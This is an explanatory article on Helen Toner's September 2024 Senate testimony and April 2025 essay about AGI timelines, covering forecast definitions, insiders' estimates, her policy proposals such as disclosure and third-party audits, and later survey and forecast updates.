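# Helen Toner's testimony and essays on AGI timelines, 2024–25

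## Helen Toner and the timelines debate before September 2024

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI), national security and policy. She leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and sat on the board of the AI company OpenAI from 2021 to 2023. In September 2024 she told a US Senate subcommittee that AI insiders took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within one to twenty years. In April 2025 she published an essay arguing that even the forecasts people called "long" had become strikingly short. Her testimony and essay are part of a debate over when AI will match human abilities across the board, a threshold most people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A small circle of specialists had argued about this for years before OpenAI released its chatbot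 ChatGPT in November 2022 and the question reached a wide public.

### Career

Toner graduated in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne in 2014 and started working on AI policy in San Francisco around 2016. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she recalled feeling that she had come late, because the boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was already well under way. She worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where, according to CSET, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy and strategy. In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing, studying Chinese and China's AI industry as an affiliate of Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI.

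Toner helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019 and became its director of strategy. Open Philanthropy funded its launch with a $55 million grant over five years. In late 2025 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that a centre for emerging technology and national security was still a fairly novel idea when CSET began. CSET's staff translate Chinese documents and gather data on publications, job postings and financial flows. For one study, they examined almost 3,000 AI tenders from the Chinese military. Their early research on chip-making machines, some of which only one or a few firms can supply, contributed to the case for controls on exports to China.

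In late 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, invited Toner to replace him on OpenAI's board, a part-time, unpaid position. She attributes the invitation partly to her knowledge of China and national security, and partly to having taken AGI seriously for several years when very few people did. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Within days, a settlement reinstated him and ended her term. Reuters reported that a staff letter about a research breakthrough named Q* had contributed to the vote, but Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that this was "totally false".

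At the time of her Senate testimony, Toner was CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants. She became interim executive director on 2 September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025) and was executive director by August 2026.

### What a timeline is a forecast of

AGI roughly means AI as capable as a human across most tasks, but experts define it in different ways, and Toner often prefers "human-level AI" or "advanced AI". A timeline is a forecast of when such a system will exist. Before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline could mean ten to twenty years and a "long" one thirty or more, but by 2025 "short" often meant under five.

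A forecast date for AGI carries little information until the forecaster states what would count as AGI. Suppose that for every kind of work there is some year in which AI first does it as well as a competent person. "AI can do most work" then becomes true at about the median of those years, while "AI outperforms people at everything" becomes true no earlier than the last of them. If AI masters bookkeeping and programming early and plumbing late, a forecaster can consistently expect a system that handles most remote work in five years and one that beats people at everything in thirty. Two people who agree about every individual task can therefore publish dates decades apart. People who name the same year can also disagree about the tasks, which is perhaps harder to notice because they appear to agree.

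Older literature used several thresholds, which Karnofsky (2016) compared in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Open Philanthropy's website. AGI, in Wikipedia's wording at the time, was a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. "High-level machine intelligence" was a lower threshold, met by a system able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. "Superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, was a higher one, met by an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

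For Open Philanthropy's own purposes Karnofsky chose a fourth term, "transformative AI", and defined it by its effects. It is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed test with three alternatives, any one of which would do:

- AI that could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
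- AI that could do the tasks making up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or over half of world wages, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Transformative AI arrives as soon as any one of several routes succeeds, whereas AGI in the strict sense arrives only once the last of many requirements is met. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be the less restrictive term, and said his forecast depended on there being many paths to it, not all of which require copying most of what a human brain does. Quoting his forecast as one of AGI therefore makes it bolder than it was.

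A bare date also leaves out the probability. The same person can believe there is "a 10% chance by 2036" and "even odds by 2060", so a headline that reports only one of the years will make that person look impatient if it picks 2036 or sceptical if it picks 2060.

### A bold claim in 2016

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He called that estimate moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. Most of his post, which is thousands of words long, defends an estimate that allows a 90% chance of no transformative AI by 2036. That he thought this defence was necessary is good evidence that opinion at the time was sceptical.

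Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had compared working to prevent evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars, and suggested that the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years off. Karnofsky thought this could be right for certain forms of AI, but he found no systematic argument for it and preferred surveys to brief public remarks. The survey he considered most useful, which Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, asked leading researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer for 10% was 2024, and the mean was 2034.

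Taken at face value, those answers supported his figure, even for a stricter threshold than his own. He did not rely on them because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. People who engage with such questions may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their estimated dates earlier, while people who extrapolate from past progress may overlook the researchers and money then entering the field, which would make their dates later. Trends in computer hardware were no more helpful. Machines might already have matched the raw processing power of a brain, but this gave little indication of when anyone would know how to use it.

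Karnofsky's main argument depended on how many separate discoveries human-level performance requires. Many people he spoke to assumed that each intellectual skill needs its own specialised method, so AI would advance one narrow field at a time. Others suspected that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms, and that a few general methods could bring rapid progress in many fields at once. Karnofsky thought the neuroscience and AI research of the time were compatible with either view. Recent results, though, had given the second some support. Deep learning had cut the best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. The same family of methods had also improved speech recognition, learned to play many Atari games without being tuned for each one, and beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March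 2016. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough.

To estimate how likely that was, he relied on three technical advisers: Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They and three other researchers were compiling a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. It was not clear that the list was long or that any of the problems would take decades of trial and error, and many seemed likely to share solutions. The group's collective subjective estimate was at least 10%.

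This is weak support for a particular number, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The advisers were friends of his, early in their careers and in no way a representative sample. The conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect to convince readers who had not taken part in them. The argument shows only that he had looked hard for a good reason to go below 10% and had not found one.

He also answered two general objections. The first was that AI researchers have a record of false alarms. He said he could find only one real episode of excessive optimism, which had ended by the mid-1970s, and that forecasters had been fairly cautious since. The second was that such an extreme development needs extreme evidence. He replied that two transitions of that size had happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. He did not give every speculative technology a 10% chance, and put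 the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% or less.

Toner describes her own thinking in those years similarly. She told The Cognitive Revolution that when she entered the field she counted as having short timelines "for the time", meaning she thought very advanced systems in "the next couple decades" were likely enough to be worth preparing for. She was motivated by the general tendency of large technologies to remake societies for better and for worse, and had never been certain that AI would prove lethal. She was recalling 2016 in a 2025 conversation about her forthcoming essay on this subject, so her account is weaker evidence than a statement from the time would be. It does fit the state of the field then. By her account, AGI was not a topic for polite society, even among machine-learning researchers, and DeepMind, the London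 laboratory that Google had bought, was almost the only place where serious researchers discussed it. In a 2025 question-and-answer piece for CSET, she said policy analysts had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about future ones.

### Toner's public position in 2024

Toner's *How to Govern AI* (2024), a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver, begins with what AI experts do not know. She observed that the Wright brothers did not know how to build an aeroplane, but everyone knew what it meant to fly, whereas AI researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Some locate it in problem solving, others in learning and adaptation, in emotions, or in having a body, and these views lead to "radically different expectations" about where the technology is heading and how fast it will get there. Her example was the old division between narrow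 AI, which people train for one task, and AGI, which could do everything a human can. ChatGPT fits neither description. It can write code and poetry and help to fix a car, but in 2024 it was far from doing everything as well as a person.

Toner was already attributing disagreement about the speed of AI progress to disagreement about what was being forecast, which is another form of the difficulty with thresholds. By CSET's summary, her message was that an incomplete understanding of AI should not prevent people from governing it. She also urged her listeners not to let the technology or its builders intimidate them.

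About three months later, she raised the same problem with an audience of mostly technical researchers. In her July talk, *Governance for Advanced General-Purpose AI* (2024), she described governments as being in "watch and wait" mode. She said thoughtful and experienced experts held "wildly different views about where the field is going" and how fast it would change, while policymakers wanted to see a consensus. The existing rules were precautionary, and most of their details had yet to be worked out. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 both identified advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in the Act and 10^26 in the order. Such a threshold lets a government act without a view on when AGI will arrive, but it also has to substitute for an account of what the danger is. Toner asked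 the researchers to supply the missing shared concepts, evidence and some agreement, and she was optimistic that they could do so within a few years.

In August, Toner and Zachary Arnold, an attorney and colleague of hers at CSET, wrote about a dispute among supporters of AI regulation. Their article for the legal publication Lawfare, *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024), distinguished "doomers", who fear that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, from "ethicists", who stress harms that AI is already doing, such as intrusive surveillance and the miserable working conditions of many data labourers. Ethicists tended to regard the existential fears as hype, or as a trick by companies to distract attention from their present conduct, while many doomers regarded present harms as trivial compared with the catastrophe they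 feared. Arnold and Toner thought the feud mainly helped the industry's lobbyists, and they proposed six policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. Toner took several of these to the Senate the following month.

They wanted better-paid and better-qualified AI staff in government, since any regulator has to keep up with the companies. They asked for investment in measurement science, because developers were running most of the risk tests themselves, with ad hoc methods that others could not reproduce. Third-party audits, in which an independent body checks a developer's products and its claims about them, would stop companies from "grading their own homework". The government could require certification for some of the AI it buys and set up a body to oversee the auditors, as the United States already does for financial accounting. The remaining proposals were a public system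 for tracking AI incidents, modeled on the one in aviation; a duty on developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information such as training data and internal test results; and clear rules on who is liable when AI does damage.

The two camps disagree partly about timelines, although Arnold and Toner do not put it that way. Someone who expects AGI within a decade has reason to rank it above today's harms, while someone who shares Ng's view has reason to call it a distraction. The six policies mostly avoid this dispute, because most of them would be worth having on either view. But an auditing profession and a science of measurement take years to build, and someone who expected AGI in two or three years would probably find the list too slow. When Arnold and Toner write that the clock is ticking, they mean the growing opposition to regulation in Washington rather than the arrival of AGI.

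The July talk, the Lawfare article and the TED talk give no date or probability for AGI, though Toner may have given one elsewhere before September 2024. When she mentioned "five or 10 years" in the TED talk, she was talking about when interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network are doing, might give a much clearer picture.

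## The Senate testimony of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 Toner testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, at a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Sam Altman and other executives had appeared at earlier hearings, but every witness at this one had left a large technology company or its board. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the other witnesses as Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist formerly at Google; William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; and David Evan Harris, a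 policy adviser who had worked at Meta.

Saunders gave the most specific forecast. He had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people might understand and control AI systems, and had resigned that February. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called it plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His main evidence was a new OpenAI model, o1, which had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. One such improvement is weak evidence for a date, but Saunders claimed only that the date was plausible and said significant gaps remained.

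### The argument against waiting

Toner chose to testify about AGI because she thought discussion of it inside the leading AI companies differed more from discussion among policymakers than on any other subject. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that outsiders often dismissed AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, but that the scientists and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered it "an entirely serious goal". Many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three.

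She then addressed the objection that nobody agrees on what AGI is. Policymakers did not need a perfect definition, she argued, because companies were spending billions of dollars and employing thousands of talented people to build machines that could do a growing share of human tasks, and they seemed to be making progress. ChatGPT may have looked like a one-off leap from outside, but its builders saw it as one step in work they had been doing for years. This is a reasonable basis for policy, but without an agreed definition, nobody can say for certain whether a forecast of one to three years has come true.

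Toner argued that the people who expected to build advanced AI also believed it could be extremely dangerous. She cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. She also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Altman. She found it jarring that companies with such expectations were not approaching safety, or the question of who gets to decide, with matching seriousness.

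Her next premise was that researchers had no agreed method for determining how fast AI was approaching AGI, comparing the capabilities of different models or assessing their risks. Methods for managing those risks were also inadequate. Training a chatbot to avoid saying certain things was a "bandaid" that was unlikely to hold as systems became smarter. Companies also had to raise enormous sums, attract scarce staff and beat their competitors to market, so at some the launch date determined how much safety work they could do.

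AI companies often argued that regulation would be premature because the science was immature. Toner drew the opposite conclusion, because the companies were building and selling more capable systems anyway, and hundreds of millions of people would be using them while the government waited for scientific consensus. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a serious counterargument in October 2026 when he said that wrong regulation is worse than none. Limited scientific understanding is a reason to fear bad rules as well as delay. Toner addressed the risk of bad rules by recommending measures that would mostly produce information and leaving stricter controls for later.

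### What she reported and what she asserted

The timelines Toner gave in her testimony were other people's estimates. She did not say who or how many were the "many" who expected AGI in 10 or 20 years or the "some" who expected it in one to three. She relied on her two and a half years on OpenAI's board and her long acquaintance with people in the industry. The one source she quoted on timing supports only the longer range. In that 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged readers to take seriously the possibility of highly powerful AI "within this decade or the next".

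Toner's own claim was more modest than the one-to-three-year forecasts. She said that human-level AI was a real possibility in the next decade or two, and that this called for significant preparation now even if the shortest estimates proved wrong. She told the senators that she did not know how long they had to prepare for smarter-than-human AI, or how hard it would be to control. Someone who considers the one-to-three-year forecasts absurd can therefore still accept her case against waiting, provided they grant a real chance of AGI by the 2040s.

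Blumenthal blurred this distinction in his opening remarks. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published on the news site Tech Policy Press, he said that AGI in 10 or 20 years was no longer far-fetched, and that one to three years was now "the latest prediction". Toner's written testimony attributed the two ranges to different people at the same time, but Blumenthal presented them as a single forecast that had moved closer.

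### The senators' questions about timing

Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. Toner said it depended entirely on how rapidly the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were correct, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong, as they might well be. Her answer shows why timelines matter, since safety procedures that are adequate for slow progress could be reckless for fast progress.

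Senator Marsha Blackburn asked how intelligence differs from agency, a system's capacity to act by itself, and whether the difference matters for AGI. Toner replied that developers could already turn chatbots into agents with a little extra software. She said these agents were still fairly basic, but that as far as she knew every top AI company was working on them. She linked systems that pursue complicated goals in the real world to the founding ambitions of AI, but again gave no date.

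At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said he would not ask when AI would be as smart as people, unless a witness wanted to answer. Saunders put the chance of something potentially catastrophic within about three years at 10% or more, and added that it would probably take longer. This estimate is not comparable to his written forecast, because a system could be catastrophically dangerous without being able to do most jobs. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system and preferred to compare performance task by task. Harris thought the answer might not matter much to the senators, because the researchers he had met at conferences on human extinction risk wanted nearly the same policies as he wanted for deepfakes and bias. Toner did not offer an answer. Blumenthal agreed with Harris, and said he would not believe anyone who told him there was no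 need to worry for five or ten years.

### The policies

Most of Toner's proposals aimed to narrow the information gap between AI companies and the government, so that lawmakers could notice advances and respond. She wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their training data, capability and safety tests, risk management, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and real-world incidents. Her list already included internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, possibly before any public release, which a rule confined to products on sale would miss. As a first step, she said Congress could write into law the reporting requirements that the Commerce Department had just proposed.

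Disclosure is of limited use if nobody knows what to measure or whether to believe the results. Toner therefore asked for federal funding, through the standards agency NIST and others, for research on how deep learning works and how to measure its progress and safety. Third-party audits, which she had discussed in a Lawfare article the previous month, would help show whether the results were reliable. Congress could require them for some systems, and the auditors would see confidential material without making it public.

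The Lawfare list did not include whistleblower protection. Existing law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the practices that worried the witnesses were legal. Employees had to guess whether, for instance, a concern was financial enough for the securities regulator to protect them. Saunders told the senators that departing OpenAI staff would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account of the hearing, lists whistleblower protection first among the recurring recommendations.

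Toner also wanted faster federal hiring and better-funded technical agencies. She told the senators that low salaries were only part of the problem, because she knew people who were eager to work for the government but could not get through its hiring process. She repeated her call for clearer liability rules, which would give developers and deployers a reason to take care before a product caused serious damage. She considered software a poor precedent, since many experts thought liability law had failed to assign responsibility for cybersecurity failures.

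Toner's last proposal allowed for her uncertainty about dates by asking Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could bring in "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly" as AI advanced. She pointed to if-then commitments, under which a developer that finds a specified dangerous capability must apply specified safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted voluntary versions. Such a rule takes effect when a capability appears, so nobody has to forecast the year. But it requires tests that detect the capability in time, and Toner had just said the science of testing was extremely immature.

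### China

Toner expected the objection that regulation would hand China the lead in AI, and Hawley asked her to expand on her answer to it. She said that China was regulating its own AI sector quite heavily and was struggling to keep up with the United States. It also faced economic problems, she said, and American export controls restricted its access to semiconductors. She concluded in writing that China was far from being poised to overtake the United States.

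She also denied that regulation must slow innovation. Her example was credit-card fraud: when rule changes made banks pay for it, they developed better card security. She argued that people distrusted AI, and that rules making it more dependable could increase sales and therefore fund more research. This second argument would still hold if China were a stronger competitor, but it applies only to light regulation. Blumenthal remarked that not everyone would agree on what a light touch is, and the framework he and Hawley had drafted included licensing, which is considerably stricter than anything on her list.

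### Was there a gap between insiders and the public?

Toner offered no measurement of the gap she described. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, which published the study. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

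A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel, while Anthropic itself polled 1,334 employees. The two groups held similar views of what AI could already do, so their disagreement was about the future, which is where Toner had also placed it. The public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did so depending on the question, but the researchers left these answers out of their percentages. The share of all adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery was therefore somewhat below 39%. Among those with a view, the share rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the question in September.

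These figures support her claim about the direction of the gap, though they come from a single company and from 2026. They fit less well with her description of a public that regards AGI as a fantasy, since around two in five adults expected something remarkable within four years. The study did not poll policymakers, the group she was mainly addressing.

### Did insiders' forecasts deserve weight?

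People who work at AI companies gain from forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Such forecasts give people a good reason to invest in a company or join it, and employees who hold equity profit when its value rises. Hawley opened the hearing by observing that the executives who had made rosy predictions to the subcommittee always seemed to have a significant financial interest in them. He was talking about the promised benefits of AI, but the same suspicion applies to predictions of when AGI will arrive.

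Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Saunders's forecast, which he gave after resigning. A company that predicts dangerous AGI within a few years also invites regulation, and the open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony says AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Self-interest could therefore lead a company to play down such forecasts as well as to exaggerate them. The forecasts could also be biased without any dishonesty, because people who already believe AGI is close are more likely to go and work on it. None of this shows whether the forecasts were wrong, and their record is better evidence on that question.

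In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

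The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), reaches a much harsher verdict. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately selects the loudest claims. The two verdicts are also more compatible than they look, because a prediction that comes true a year late misses its deadline, but Todd advised reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Stretching the one-to-three-year forecasts by the same factor would give one to nine years, or as late as 2033. Todd did not propose the rule for periods that long, and success at predicting benchmarks and revenue is only indirect evidence about AGI.

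The shortest forecasts Toner relayed extend to September 2027. Hassabis's estimate has moved closer to that date but is still later. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). By October he was saying two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

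In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

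## The April 2025 essay on "long" timelines

On 1 April 2025, Toner launched a newsletter, *Rising Tide*, with an essay titled *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She subtitled it "The prospect of reaching human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring". In her September 2024 testimony, she had told senators that many insiders at AI companies expected AGI within 10 or 20 years. By April, people known for thinking AGI was far off were giving much the same range.

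### The argument

Toner began by recalling how bold it had once been to expect anything like human-level AI before 2050. Her example was a 2016 post in which Karnofsky took 8,500 words to defend a 10% chance by 2036. She also said she would mostly avoid the term "AGI" and preferred "human-level AI" because it sounds vaguer, which leads people to ask "human-level at what?" and how anyone would measure it. She thought those questions appropriate as long as nobody used them to deny that AI systems were becoming more capable.

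Toner wrote that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines wanted to start preparing right away because the work could take years or decades. People with long timelines replied that there was no evidence AI would become very advanced any time soon, and they wanted to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions instead. Some of them dismissed AGI as science fiction, while others left it for later.

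Toner argued that "this debate made sense" because each side's policy followed from its forecast. She did not try to settle who had been right. Both sides also implicitly agreed that preparation is worth the trouble if the technology may be only a couple of decades away.

Predictions then shifted to earlier dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord retells Toner's argument and uses Dario Amodei's predictions to show what "short" now means. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he called 2030 almost certainly the latest date. Meanwhile, many staunch proponents of long timelines had come to expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Anyone who accepted the old premise and now holds that view can still oppose a particular preparation as useless or too expensive,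 but can no longer justify waiting on the grounds that AI is too far off.

This argument works only against people who gave AGI lower priority because they thought it was far away. It doesn't affect someone who put surveillance ahead of AGI because its victims are already suffering, or because nobody knew what would make AGI safer, since neither reason depends on when AGI arrives. Arnold and Toner had described people of this kind in their Lawfare article, so Toner knew that the dispute was about more than timelines.

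In the old debate, the preparations at issue were research on AI safety, an international consensus on which systems are too dangerous to build or deploy, and security strong enough to stop adversaries from stealing the most advanced systems. An AI-generated abstract of Toner's essay, on a bibliographic website, gives a longer list for the present: research on measurement, interpretability and alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), independent verification, an international consensus on safety, and more technical expertise in government. She had already asked the Senate for most of these.

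Her own forecast was less definite than the essay's title might suggest. Asked on The Cognitive Revolution that spring whether she had always had short timelines, she said she still did not know if she had them. The label had come to mean expecting superintelligence before the end of the 2020s, and she was much more uncertain than that. She thought advanced AI was likely enough to warrant "quite a lot of preparation", which she distinguished from thinking it was very likely within three or five years.

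### Convergence and urgency

Toner's title makes a claim about forecasts, and her subtitle makes a separate one about how people should react to them. Preparation would be urgent as long as the forecasters giving early dates might be right, however much others disagreed with them. If everyone agreed on 2045, a preparation that takes five years could wait until the late 2030s.

Suppose, for illustration, that a working system of third-party audits takes eight years to build, including the legislation, the tests and the training of auditors. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the work had to start by 2020. Someone who read Toner's essay in April 2025 and was certain of 2028 was already five years late, and would have done better to look for something quick, such as a disclosure rule. Someone certain of 2035 had less than two years left, because the work would have to start by 2027. With a certain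 date of 2045, the work could wait until 2037, so a date twenty years away does not by itself make an eight-year project urgent.

Waiting is riskier when the forecast is uncertain. Suppose a government's best guess is 2045, but it sees a 20% chance of arrival before 2035, a 30% chance between 2035 and 2045, and a 50% chance of arrival later or never. If it starts work on the audits in 2027, they will be ready in 2035, with a 20% chance of being too late. If it starts in 2037, they will be ready in 2045, and that chance rises to 50%.

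Starting early is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that AI arrives in the years when only an early start would have the audits ready (here 2035 to 2045), *L* is the harm the audits would then prevent, and *C* is the extra expense and risk of starting early. If *p* is 30%, *L* has to be a little over three times *C*, and if *p* is 10%, more than ten times. That is a low bar for a technology whose own developers talk of catastrophe, but it is harder to meet if the audits are poor, which makes *L* small, and *C* has to include the risk of training a profession to test for the wrong things.

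Ord argues for the same kind of hedging in his Forethought essay. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. He also thinks that no one can wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably will not until the events are under way. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. He applies the same reasoning to the chance that AI arrives late. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so he no longer thinks it is too late to write one.

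### Have the forecasts converged?

Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Facebook and then Meta, is probably the best-known sceptic. In 2017 he said that machines were still decades away from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). In a 2024 interview he said it would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because there were problems that nobody had run into yet. On another occasion he allowed that five to ten years was possible if every plan succeeded, but said this would almost certainly not happen.

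People often quote LeCun as saying human-level AI is ten years away. Digital Watch's headline, *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*, does this, although the text beneath it reads "at least a decade", which is a minimum rather than an estimate. "Decades" from 2017 means 2037 at the earliest, and "at least a decade" from 2024 means 2034 at the earliest. His lower limit therefore moved about three years earlier, although the change in wording made the wait seem to have halved.

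Part of the shortening that Toner noticed is therefore due to the passing of time. A forecast of 2045 was thirty years off in 2015 and counted as long, but by 2025 it was twenty years off without anyone having changed their mind. This weakens the idea that sceptics have changed their views, but not her case for preparation, which depends only on how many years are left.

Other forecasts did change, by much more than the passage of time can explain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait fell by about 30% in that one year. The researchers still disagreed widely. Ord, who reproduces both sets of results, notes that the 80% ranges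 in the combined answers ran from years to centuries.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is a better example than LeCun of a sceptic with a definite date. His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. He thinks simple extrapolation from AI's economic impact gives about a decade, but he expects the trends to slow down. In 2023 he, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By the time Ord wrote in 2026, Erdil's forecast had moved earlier and Kokotajlo's later, bringing the two closer together. Even so, a median of 2045 gives only limited support to the case for preparation, because in the illustration above that date permits delay until 2037, unless Erdil also allows a fair chance of earlier arrival.

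One reader objected that expert surveys did not support Toner's view, citing a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% of AI researchers surveyed doubted that current approaches would achieve AGI. The reader took this to imply longer timelines, but the survey question was about methods, not dates. A researcher may expect today's methods to fail and a better one to appear within ten years. LeCun and Richard Sutton, both Turing Award winners, are pursuing approaches that do not depend on making language models larger. In 2024 Sutton put the chance that people would "understand intelligence" by 2030 at 25%. The AAAI figure is evidence against very early dates, since there is little time before 2028 to invent a replacement and make it work, but it is much weaker evidence against AGI by 2040.

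A single date also doesn't show how unsure many forecasters are. In a forecast reproduced in Ord's Forethought essay, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Erdil's 2045 falls inside that range, although it is for a different milestone.

The shortest forecasts have since moved again. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, which is a much narrower achievement than mastering every office job. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of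 arriving before 2029. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose median for AI that learns on the job like a human had been 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

The whole range of forecasts has moved closer to the present, and its near end has moved faster than its far end. Forecasts of three and twenty years would both have counted as short before ChatGPT, but they still differ by a factor of nearly seven, so "convergence" is a misleading word for the shift.

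### Whose timelines?

A reader posted the opening of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter thought she should have specified that long timelines had become short among the people she knew in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter suggested that the physicists might not know the latest AI, or that people in tech might not know physics well enough to see how much was left to do.

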